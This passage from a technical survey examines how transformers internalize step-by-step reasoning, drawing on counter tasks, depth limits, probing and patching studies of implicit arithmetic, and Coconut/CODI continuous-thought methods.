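| 12 million | 25 | 296 | 256 | 74 |
| 20 million | 4 | 512 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 20 million | 10 | 512 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 20 million | 25 | 344 | 512 | 86 |

Across these sizes, extra width raised the success rate more than extra depth did, and the 25-layer networks did poorly. The vertical picture predicts the opposite, because only the 25-layer networks had a layer for every step. Counters modulo 11 and 13 gave similar results.

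The comparison is confounded because most of the deeper networks also had fewer attention heads. In separate tests on parity, adding heads without enlarging the hidden states consistently raised the success rate. The 4-layer and 10-layer networks with 20 million parameters avoid this problem because they have the same number of heads and the same hidden state size, and differ only in depth and MLP width.

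Success rates are also indirect evidence about where a network computes the steps, because they measure how often training finds a solution. A 25-layer network may be harder to train at the learning rate all the networks shared, and a successful 10-layer network could still work through some steps in order. Activation patching could test whether it does. If a network computes the state after 12 steps at some layer and relies on it, replacing that state should shift the final answer by a predictable amount.

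### Twenty-five steps in five layers

A network can do the steps in parallel without enormous width. The log T construction by Liu and colleagues does this for any finite machine. For a counter, each layer doubles the number of inputs that a position has summed. The table shows this for the inputs 3, 5, 6, 2, 4, 1, 6, starting from state 0 and counting modulo 7.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
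|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| After layer 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| After layer 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Each position adds the value one place to its left in layer 1, two places to its left in layer 2, and four places to its left in layer 3. The last position then holds 6, the remainder of the whole sum (27), and the network never computes the states one after another.

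The same method works for machines that don't add numbers. Each input is a rule that maps each state to the next one, and two consecutive rules combine into a single rule. A layer can therefore combine neighbouring rules before the network has computed which state the machine is in.

For a counter that runs for T steps, Tsilivis and colleagues' version of this construction needs ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ layers, which is four for 15 steps and five for 20 or 25. Their four-layer networks also succeeded on the longer tasks, so they can't have relied on doubling alone and must combine more than two values at once in at least one layer.

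Attention makes counters easy to compute in one layer. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all the inputs computes their average, which determines their sum because the number of inputs is fixed. The MLP then only needs to compute the remainder. Liu and colleagues describe this solution for parity, and they saw heads with evenly spread attention in some of their trained networks.

Two linked counters are enough for S₃, the group of rearrangements of three objects, although a plain sum would lose the order of the inputs. Each rearrangement is a rotation, possibly combined with a swap. One counter tracks whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. The other adds the rotations modulo 3, reversing a rotation's sign if the number of earlier swaps is odd. A network can therefore compute the parity of the swaps in one layer and add the signed rotations in the next.

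Another example is a walker on a line with a wall at each end. A step into a wall has no effect, so adding up all the moves can give the wrong position. But once the walker has hit a wall, its earlier moves no longer matter. Liu and colleagues proved that two layers are enough to find the latest wall hit and add up the moves since then, however long the line and the walk. In a trained network, they found heads that attended to the walker's visits to the two ends, as this solution requires.

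### What a fixed number of layers can't absorb

Liu and colleagues showed that for any machine that breaks down into counters and simple memories linked in a fixed order, a fixed number of layers is enough to simulate it, however many steps it runs. They call such machines solvable. The number of layers depends on the machine.

Rearrangements of five objects can't be broken down this way. The smallest machine of this kind has 60 states, one for each arrangement of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and width that grows only polynomially with the number of steps, will fail on such a machine once the input is long enough. The proof assumes that the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most theorists believe. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, and NC¹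 allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Tracking five or more objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that every other state-tracking problem in the class can be converted into this one.

For these machines, the advantage of width over depth should therefore disappear on long inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that a transformer can handle any finite machine by repeating one block of layers a number of times proportional to log T. If the depth stays fixed, the width has to grow faster than any polynomial, again assuming the two classes differ. The number of written steps also has to grow faster than log T. In the paper's training experiments, the depth networks needed to learn hard machines closely matched the theory. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax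 Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites this result as a sign that logarithmic depth may be necessary in practice.

Without attention, a network may have to be very wide even for a task easier than this. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied networks that combine k elements of a finite group, a task that includes counters. They proved that two-layer networks trained from very small initial weights need width exponential in k to learn the task perfectly, whereas deeper networks can combine neighbouring pairs in about log k layers.

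The machines that Tsilivis and colleagues used to compare width and depth were all counters, which a fixed number of layers can handle, so the comparison doesn't show that width would also help more than depth for five objects. Liu and colleagues trained networks on five objects for 100 steps and found that machines in which order matters generally needed more layers than simple counters. The limit on what a fixed number of layers can handle applies to very long inputs, so it doesn't rule out success at 100 steps.

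### Errors on unfamiliar inputs

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested their networks on lists that contained more large numbers than the training lists. For the counter modulo 3, the inputs 0, 1 and 2 were equally common in training but made up 4%, 32% and 64% of the test inputs. Nearly all the networks that wrote out their steps and succeeded on familiar lists also succeeded on these. The internalized networks succeeded much less often. In two published runs, for counters modulo 3 and 4, accuracy on the unfamiliar lists fell as training deleted more of the steps.

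Each written step combines one state with one input. For a counter modulo 3, there are only nine such combinations, and all occur constantly in training. A network that has learned them can handle any list. But after several deletions, the network has to combine many inputs at once. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the MLP has trouble learning to find remainders for so many numbers together from evenly distributed lists.

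The sums fit this explanation. In training, 25 inputs modulo 3 add up to 25 on average. In the unfamiliar lists they add up to 40, a total that fewer than one in 5,000 training lists reach. If the network adds the inputs before finding the remainder, its MLP was rarely trained on such totals. Each further deletion adds another input to the jump and produces larger totals, so accuracy should fall gradually, as it did in the two runs.

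Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in parity networks, whose accuracy fell when the number of ones was unusual for the training data. Networks that processed the inputs one at a time kept perfect accuracy, including a transformer that wrote its steps and attended mainly to recent text. That transformer also worked on lists longer than those in training, where the single-pass transformers' accuracy dropped sharply.

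The errors suggest that the internalized networks combine many inputs before they find the remainder. A network that used the doubling method exactly would find a remainder after every addition, so it would never handle a sum above 2(n − 1), and large totals would cause no errors. Extra layers improved accuracy on unfamiliar lists for parity, perhaps because they allow more intermediate remainders, but deeper networks for counters modulo 3 and 5 still had the weakness.

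Because of these failures, Tsilivis and colleagues also define a weaker form of internalization for a single distribution of questions. It requires the fast network's average loss on that distribution to be within some small ε of the slow procedure's. A network can meet this requirement and still give wrong answers to rare questions. It can even give different answers from the slow procedure on common questions, as long as their average losses are close.

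The multiplication networks of Deng, Bai and their colleagues may have a similar weakness, since their test problems resembled the training problems. Multiplying numbers made up mostly of eights and nines would be a comparable test, because it produces column sums that are rare among random pairs.

### Why prime counters are harder

How often internalization succeeds also depends on n. Tsilivis and colleagues tried counters modulo every n from 3 to 17 and found noticeably lower success rates when n was prime. Counters modulo 13 and 17 were harder than those modulo 14, 15 and 16, despite having a similar number of states. Widening the MLPs from 256 to 2,048 helped with all the counters, but less with the prime ones.

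Their explanation is that a network can split some counters into smaller ones. For example, a counter modulo 12 can run as two counters, one modulo 3 and one modulo 4, because each pair of remainders matches exactly one number from 0 to 11.

| | Inputs | Sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 12 | 7, 10, 5 | 22 | 10 |
| Modulo 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Modulo 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 |

Counters modulo 3 and 4 can together replace a counter modulo 12. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. A counter modulo n can't be split in this way if n is a prime or a power of a prime. Two counters modulo 4 would always agree, so they couldn't replace a counter modulo 16.

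Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this splitting saves space in a transformer that uses the doubling method. If n splits into m prime powers N_1, …, N_m, their construction needs an MLP width of

4(N_1 + … + N_m) + 2m + 4.

They conjecture that counters with a smaller representation need fewer training examples and are therefore easier to internalize. The table shows the results of their formula for the six largest counters they tried.

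| n | Prime powers | MLP width in the construction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3, 4 | 36 |
| 13 | 13 | 58 |
| 14 | 2, 7 | 44 |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 40 |
| 16 | 16 | 70 |
| 17 | 17 | 74 |

The conjecture fits moduli 14 and 15 but not 16. A counter modulo 16 needs more width than one modulo 13, yet it was easier to internalize. All six widths are far below 256, so even the narrower networks were wide enough for this construction.

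Another possible explanation is that a network can learn some counters in parts. A network that computes only whether the total is odd or even can rule out half of the 16 possible answers, and computing the remainder after division by 4 rules out half of the rest. Each part improves the predictions before the network has learned the whole counter. A counter with 13 possible answers has no such parts because 13 is prime, which would explain why 16 is easier than 13.

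The proof by Marchetti and colleagues gives this idea some support. Their two-layer networks learn a group one component at a time, and for counters these components are waves like those in the Fourier code for digits. With 16 states, one wave distinguishes only odd from even, but with a prime number of states, every wave except the constant one distinguishes all the states. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether networks that learn to count modulo 16 get odd and even right first.

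The pentagonal prism that Bai and colleagues found in their network represents a digit by its remainders after division by 2 and by 5, the prime factors of 10. Because 11 is prime, digits in base 11 can't be split this way, so training a similar network on multiplication in base 11 could show whether a prime base makes the written steps harder to internalize.

### All lengths at once

The gradual schedule is unnecessary for counters. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks on a fixed mixture of all its stages, choosing a stage at random for every batch. Each question came with an extra token specifying how long the answer should be. At test time, the same network could answer directly or write out all its steps, depending on this token.

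With the mixture, the network learned to answer directly from the same total number of examples as with the schedule. For 25 steps, about one batch in 25 trains direct answers, so the network gets roughly as much direct practice as in the last stage of the schedule. Mixing the stages also worked for the network without attention that learned noisy parity from hints.

These results show that training doesn't have to present the stages in order. The network may still learn them in order, since the mixture always includes versions with most of the steps present. Learning those could help it with versions that have fewer steps, much as learning to multiply short numbers seems to help with long ones.

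The mixture also helps on unfamiliar lists, where the network can recover much of the accuracy lost to internalization if it writes out all its steps. A network trained on the gradual schedule does not recover this accuracy, because the last stages of its training contain no full solutions. With the mixture, a single network can therefore answer familiar questions quickly and work through unfamiliar ones step by step, as long as the user knows which kind of question it is.

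## Word problems: intermediate results or shortcuts

After stepwise internalization, Mistral 7B could still solve many word problems without written steps, even though each problem needs its own sequence of operations. A model that answers such a problem directly might compute each intermediate result internally or reach the answer some other way.

### Probing for each intermediate value

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, looked for the intermediate results of short chains of equations. In one five-step problem, E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5 and A = B − 1, and the model has to give A. The values, in order, are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. The first equation counts as a step, though it needs no calculation.

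Yu compared the Mistral 7B that Deng and colleagues had trained on GSM8K using stepwise internalization with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model ten times as large. Qwen had no such training, and Yu just instructed it to answer directly.

Yu fitted a linear probe for each combination of layer and step, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Each probe predicted one of the 20 possible values, 0 to 19. Yu fitted the probes on 1,600 problems and tested them on 400 others.

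In Mistral, the values became readable one after another. The probe for the second value improved sharply at about layer 20 of 32 on three-step problems and about layer 23 on four-step problems. On five-step problems, the last two values had still not appeared by the final layer. In Qwen, the probes found the first value and the answer in the later layers but could hardly find the values in between, especially in longer problems. Yu suspected that Qwen was guessing from experience instead of working through the steps.

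But Qwen was much more accurate. The table shows the percentage of direct answers that were correct, including on two tests in which Yu reversed the order of the equations or divided every number by 10.

| Model | Steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, internalized | 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral, internalized | 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Mistral, internalized | 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
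| Qwen, prompted | 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen, prompted | 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen, prompted | 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 |

Guessing among 20 values would be right 5% of the time, so Mistral's answers to the five-step problems were no more useful than guesses. But Qwen2.5 models as small as 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly all the problems in every format when they wrote out the steps.

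The two models differ in size, depth and general training, so internalization may not explain why their probe results differ. Mistral had also learned to drop its steps on problems written in English, so bare equations may have been unfamiliar to it. That could explain part of its low accuracy.

Linear probes can miss values stored in a nonlinear form, so failing to find the values in Qwen is weak evidence that it never computed them. Yu also probed only the last token. Qwen has all the information it needs to compute D when it processes D = E − 5, so it could compute D there and pass only later results to the last token.

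The accuracies on reversed problems fit this possibility. In reversed order, A = B − 1 comes first and E = 8 comes last, so the network can't compute any of the values until it has read nearly the whole problem. Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems fell from 65% to 15% when the order was reversed.

Yu did not intervene on the hidden states, so the orderly sequence in Mistral is suggestive but does not show that the model uses the values the probes found. Mistral also may not compute these values in the layers where they become readable, since attention heads may copy them there from earlier positions.

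### A network that passes results along

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) intervened on networks they had trained themselves. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch directly on questions and answers, so it had no written steps to internalize. Each problem had one to five additions or subtractions, such as a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d. The arithmetic was modulo 23, so every number fit in a single token.

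The network learned the task as long as the equations came in the order of calculation. It solved all the new problems with up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven, although it had never trained on more than five. Lin and colleagues had also removed test problems that began with the same calculations as a training problem, so the network could not recall an intermediate result. Direct training failed on the counters of Tsilivis and colleagues, but those had at least 15 steps, whereas the training data here included problems with only one or two.

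To find where the network kept its results, Lin and colleagues used activation patching. Replacing single hidden states had little effect, so they replaced small blocks covering two neighbouring tokens and two neighbouring layers. They measured the effect as

(ℓ_clean − ℓ_patched) / ℓ_clean,

where ℓ is the logit of the correct answer before and after the patch. When the inserted states came from a problem with a different first number, the largest effects were at the end of each equation. They also moved to higher layers from one equation to the next, as the vertical picture predicts.

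A second experiment tested what these states contain. The researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations, sometimes without changing the second result.

| Equations | a | d | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Same d: a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10, c = 1 + d | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Different d: a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4, c = 1 + d | 5 | 9 | 10 |

If the network computes d and then works only with d, the states after the second equation should be interchangeable between the first two problems, even though a differs. Lin and colleagues found this pattern. The effect of patching faded between the second and third equations when d was the same, but stayed strong when d was different. This is better evidence than a successful probe because it tests what the later calculation uses from these states.

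Another experiment limited how far back each token could attend. Each equation is six tokens long. When a token could attend only to itself and the five before it, the network could no longer solve five-step problems, but its accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous equation. The network can therefore pass a result from each equation to the next, instead of collecting all the numbers at the end of the problem.

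This network stores its results at the ends of the equations, where Yu placed no probes. It also handles up to seven steps with 12 layers, so Mistral's 32 layers should be enough for five steps. Mistral's limit probably comes from what it learned in training, not from its depth. Patching with matched values of D could show whether Mistral, too, relies on the values the probes found.

Longer chains may still need more layers when every step looks up a fact. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks from random weights to answer questions that join two, three or four facts. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of facts, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. With counters, four layers could handle 25 steps. The likely reason is that two counter steps combine into one simple addition,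 while two lookups combine into a new table of facts.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* describes three stages in networks trained from random weights. The networks first memorize, then generalize to questions like those in training, and finally generalize to questions from a different distribution. According to the paper, generalizing the second lookup depends on seeing questions with specific combinations of facts in training.

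### When the equations come in any order

Lin and colleagues then shuffled the equations in the training problems. The resulting network still solved every two-step problem, but when the equations were in random order, it solved only 83% of three-step, 53% of four-step and 37% of five-step problems. Most of its errors occurred where an equation subtracts a variable from a number, as in b = 3 − a.

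The following two problems show why this matters.

| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b | a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = 4 + b |
| Step by step | 8, 5, 9 | 8, −5, −1 (which is 22 modulo 23) |
| Adding the numbers with their signs | 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9 | 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15 |

In the first problem, a network can add up the numbers without finding a or b, and the order of the equations makes no difference. In the second, the same shortcut gives the wrong answer, because subtracting a also reverses the signs of the 6 and the 2.

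In general, each step after the first has the form

v_t = s_t · v_{t−1} + c_t,

where c_t is the number in the equation with its sign, and s_t is −1 if the equation subtracts the variable and 1 otherwise. Substituting each equation into the next gives

v_T = c_T + s_T c_{T−1} + s_T s_{T−1} c_{T−2} + … + s_T s_{T−1} … s_2 v_1.

The shortcut treats every s as 1. A network could instead work out the correct signs and add everything at once, a parallel solution like the one for rearrangements of three objects. For the second problem, this gives 4 + 3 − 8 = −1. Correct answers to problems with subtracted variables therefore don't prove that a network computes the intermediate results. The conclusion that the network trained on ordered equations computes them depends on the patching experiments.

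The table shows the percentage scores of several networks on five-step problems in random order after training on shuffled equations. The columns give the number of equations that subtract a variable. Guessing would score about 4%.

| Network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer GPT-2, random starting weights | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Medium, pre-trained | 100 | 90 | 83 | 35 | 8 |
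| the same, twice as many problem templates | 100 | 97 | 92 | 70 | 26 |
| the same, with 500,000 five-step templates | 100 | 100 | 95 | 81 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pre-trained | 100 | 89 | 81 | 74 | 61 |

The small network's scores were close to those the shortcut would produce, but the ordered network's accuracy hardly varied with the number of subtracted variables, even on seven-step problems.

Lin and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't fix the flaw, but their results for the larger networks allow a milder interpretation. A network that treated every s as 1 would solve almost none of the problems with three subtracted variables, yet the best GPT-2 Medium solved 81% of them. That model must have learned either to compute some intermediate values or to keep track of the signs. The hardest problems were also rare in training. Each later equation had a one in four chance of subtracting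 its variable, so all four subtracted theirs in only about 100 of the original 25,000 five-step templates.

Lin and colleagues used patching to study the pre-trained GPT-2 Medium. They changed the first number in three-step problems and recorded which positions affected the answer. Only the number tokens and the output position mattered, unless the next equation subtracted the variable, in which case the variable's own token mattered too. The network therefore seems to mix the two methods, adding numbers directly where it can and using a variable's value where it has to.

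### Direct answers from large general-purpose models

In the same study, Lin and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to solve three-step problems without writing any steps. Nobody had trained these large models to drop written steps from such problems. GPT-4o's accuracy was nearly 100% when no equation subtracted a variable, but about 30% when two did.

The results were similar when the researchers wrote the equations as sentences such as "A's number of apples equals 4 plus 14". The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of subtracted variables.

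| Model | Order of the statements | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | order of calculation | 94 | 47 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | shuffled | 88 | 39 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | order of calculation | 98 | 79 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | shuffled | 85 | 64 | 20 |

GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two of them, so the number of steps can't explain these failures. Adding signed numbers would produce this pattern, but so would any other difficulty with expressions like 6 − c, and the researchers examined only these models' answers. All four models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how well the much stronger models released since would do.

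Yu's results also suggest that Qwen2.5-72B does more than add signed numbers. That shortcut works equally well with the equations in any order, but reversing them halved Qwen's accuracy from 83% to 42% on problems with three operations (four steps by Yu's count, three by Lin and colleagues'). Lin and colleagues found that order mattered much less than whether variables were subtracted. Some of the disagreement may come from the studies' different problem formats and Yu's use of a compressed version of the model.

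Telling a model to answer directly is also a crude way to measure what it can do without written steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes a more controlled method for open models, in which the experimenters alter the model's written reasoning and then make the model answer. In one version, they replace the reasoning with the question text, repeated to fill the same space. This keeps the extra token positions but removes the intermediate results. In one of the tasks, the model has to give an object's final orientation after a series of rotations. There are 60 possible orientations, so guessing is rarely right, and adding signed numbers doesn't help.

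### Arithmetic from many small rules

Language models may not use the method taught in school even for a single arithmetic operation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how pre-trained models answer prompts with two numbers, such as "226 − 68 =". The models were Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, none of which had extra training in arithmetic.

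Activation patching in Llama 3 8B showed that a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and upper layers produce the answer. Replacing everything outside this circuit with average values left the correct answer's logit, relative to the highest logit, at 96% of its original value. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLPs were enough for each operator.

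Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, for example, and pass that information on to later layers. If h_n is the strength of neuron n's response and v_n(r) is how strongly its output favours the answer r, the neurons together raise the logit of r by roughly

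Σ_n h_n v_n(r).

For 226 − 68, the layer 24 neuron favours 158 and all the numbers near it. If another neuron favoured numbers ending in 8, the two would overlap only on 158, 168 and 178. Further neurons could separate those three, so no single neuron has to compute the difference. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and they matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

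They tested the heuristics account by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The heuristics account therefore has causal support that Yu's account of Mistral lacks.

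The rules also help explain some errors. On prompts the model got wrong, the applicable neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support than on prompts it got right, because some failed to activate when they should have or supported the correct number only weakly. A lack of rules was not the problem, since the prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average.

These findings are compatible with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. A neuron that responds to even numbers could use the helix's period-2 wave, and one that responds to a range of numbers could use the slower waves. Nikankin and colleagues regard such waves as one part of a larger mechanism.

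It is less clear how far the account extends to multiplication with internalized steps. The models in this study read a number such as 226 as a single token, but Bai and colleagues' network reads one digit at a time, which makes column-by-column methods easier. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with single-digit tokens might give different results.

Their prompts also contain only one operation, so they do not show whether a model computes intermediate results in longer problems. A network could use one bag of heuristics to find d from a, store d, and then use another to find c, carrying out the steps in order even though no step follows a written algorithm.

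## Written steps replaced by hidden vectors

A model that has fully internalized its steps has to start its answer after a single pass through its layers. Coconut (Hao and colleagues, 2024) and CODI (Zhenyi Shen and colleagues, 2025) also remove the written steps but keep some extra passes. With both methods, the model runs several times before answering, with its own hidden states fed back as inputs. These vectors, called continuous thoughts, don't correspond to words, so nobody can read them as text.

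### How continuous thoughts work

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, describe both methods with one update rule. Let E(x) be the input vectors for the question x, and e_1, …, e_t the continuous thoughts so far. A pass through the network F gives a final-layer hidden state at the last position, which becomes the next input:

h_t = F(E(x), e_1, …, e_t)

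e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

In Coconut, g is the identity function, so the hidden state goes back to the first layer unchanged. CODI first passes the hidden state through a small trained projection. After a fixed number of continuous thoughts, six in most of the experiments below, the model returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

Coconut's training removes the written steps in stages. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the GSM8K training data. A company has 600 employees, 30% got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the question is how many got neither. The table shows the training text that follows the question, with two continuous thoughts (each marked v) replacing every deleted step.

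| Stage | Training text after the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 × 30/100 = 180, 600 × 10/100 = 60, 600 − 240 = 360, answer 360 |
| 1 | v v, 600 × 10/100 = 60, 600 − 240 = 360, answer 360 |
| 2 | v v v v, 600 − 240 = 360, answer 360 |
| 3 | v v v v v v, answer 360 |

The loss covers only the remaining written tokens, so the first two vectors only have to help the model predict those tokens, whether or not they represent 180.

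CODI trains one network without stages, both as a teacher that writes out its reasoning steps and as a student that uses continuous thoughts instead. Training also brings the student's hidden states at selected positions closer to the teacher's.

The extra passes increase the number of layers that can run in sequence. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so without continuous thoughts its first answer token can depend on at most 12 layers in sequence. With six continuous thoughts, information can pass through all 12 layers seven times, for a total of 84. Placeholders and separator tokens add positions but don't increase this total.

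### How much the extra passes help

Aswal and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B on two tasks, GSM8K and ProsQA. In ProsQA, sentences such as "Every A is a B" link made-up categories into a graph, and the model has to find which category the links lead to.

They also trained two controls. The placeholder model goes through the same training stages as Coconut but has fixed, learned vectors in place of the fed-back hidden states, so it gets the extra positions without the extra depth. The mixed-stage model is Coconut with 30% of its training updates taken from stages other than the current one. The table gives percentage accuracy with and without the continuous thoughts (or placeholders) at test time.

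| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | removed | GSM8K, GPT-2 | removed | GSM8K, Llama | removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – | 53.3 | – |
| Placeholders | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

On GSM8K, Coconut beats the placeholder model by nine points with GPT-2 and six with Llama, so the extra depth seems to help with word problems. CODI matches written steps with GPT-2 but not with Llama. On ProsQA, the placeholder model does nearly as well as Coconut, and Coconut doesn't need its continuous thoughts.

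The mixed-stage GPT-2 does better on GSM8K without its continuous thoughts, probably because its training kept returning to the first stage, where the model has no continuous thoughts and writes out every step. Removing them may switch the model back to written reasoning, as with the counter networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on all stages at once. If so, the 39.1% doesn't measure how well the model answers directly.

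### The case for meaningful vectors

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that continuous thoughts are compressed versions of written steps. They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using Coconut and CODI, then compared the continuous thoughts for 1,000 GSM8K training problems with the hidden states at the ends of the corresponding written steps. A linear map from one to the other raised their cosine similarity by 0.61. When they applied the model's output map to the continuous thoughts, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

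However, both sets of vectors come from the same questions, so they would share information about the numbers and the topic even if the continuous thoughts contained no intermediate results. Comparing the map's success with its success on a placeholder model would show how much this shared information contributes.

Chang and colleagues also intervened on the vectors. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the target answer.

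| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all continuous thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early one towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early one along the gradient that favours the answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Insert all of them from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |

The two edits to an early vector had the largest effects, and the gradient step made the target answer about 2.8 times as likely. The answer is therefore sensitive to that vector, but this doesn't show that the vector encodes a step of the solution. The gradient is by definition the direction that raises the answer's probability fastest, so a step along it should make the answer more likely in any network whose answer depends on the vector.

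The other rows give less support. Chang and colleagues call the early vectors causal hubs, yet nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same when they removed every continuous thought, and keeping the first one prevented only two answers in a hundred from changing. They also report that 48% of transplants from another problem pushed the model towards that problem's answer, which they interpret as evidence that a reasoning plan was transferred. If the figure counts how often the other answer became more likely, chance would give about 50%.

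Finally, the researchers used their findings to adjust the vectors while the models answered test questions, without further training. Accuracy rose in all 120 comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Chance is unlikely to explain such consistent gains, but each one is small. The largest, from 50.4% to 52.2% for Coconut on Qwen3-8B, amounts to about 24 more correct answers on the 1,319 test problems. The scores listed for this model in the search over settings are identical to its reported test scores, so the researchers may have chosen the settings using the same questions.

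### Patterns that also appear in the controls

Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's vectors on ProsQA as a search process in which early continuous thoughts represent several routes through the graph at once and later ones narrow them down. Aswal and colleagues tested this by stopping the model after k continuous thoughts, making it continue with the word "Every", and measuring the probability of each category k links from the start (or one link, for k = 0). For GPT-2, the table shows the percentage of cases in which the category on the correct route was the most probable of these candidates.

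| Continuous thoughts so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 64 | 65 | 63 | 85 | 93 |
| Placeholders | 65 | 65 | 72 | 89 | 97 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 91 | 91 | 89 | 87 | 71 |
| GPT-2 without task training | 81 | 69 | 56 | 51 | 58 |

Coconut's scores rise, as they would if the model were searching, but so do those of the placeholder model, which feeds no hidden states back. The mixed-stage model does feed them back, yet it shows the opposite trend. GPT-2 without task training ranks the right category first in 81% of cases at the start but solves only 2% of the problems, so a good ranking here is weak evidence of reasoning.

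The probe uses "Every", which is how a written step begins, so it may partly measure the model's ability to write the step that comes after k continuous thoughts. The mixed-stage model is still trained to do this at every stage, which could explain its high early scores.

The second pattern concerns arithmetic. If CODI uses its continuous thoughts as a scratchpad, intermediate results such as 180 and 60 should be readable from them. Aswal and colleagues applied the output map at each of seven positions and checked whether the decoded tokens included one of the problem's intermediate results. For CODI with GPT-2, they did in 75%, 73%, 71% and 70% of problems at the odd positions, but in only 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.5% at the even ones. The odd positions seem to store results and the even ones seem to compute them.

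But results were also readable from the controls, and more often from the least accurate one.

| Model | Results readable, GPT-2 | Accuracy | Results readable, Llama | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task training | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| Placeholders | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
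| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |

With Llama, the most accurate of these models has the results that are hardest to read, and CODI's regular alternation disappears. The results also don't appear in the order of the written steps. In CODI with GPT-2, the tokens decoded at the first position match the first written step in 64% of problems. The match rate falls to 15% for the third position and step and 3% for the fifth, partly because shorter problems have no fifth step to match.

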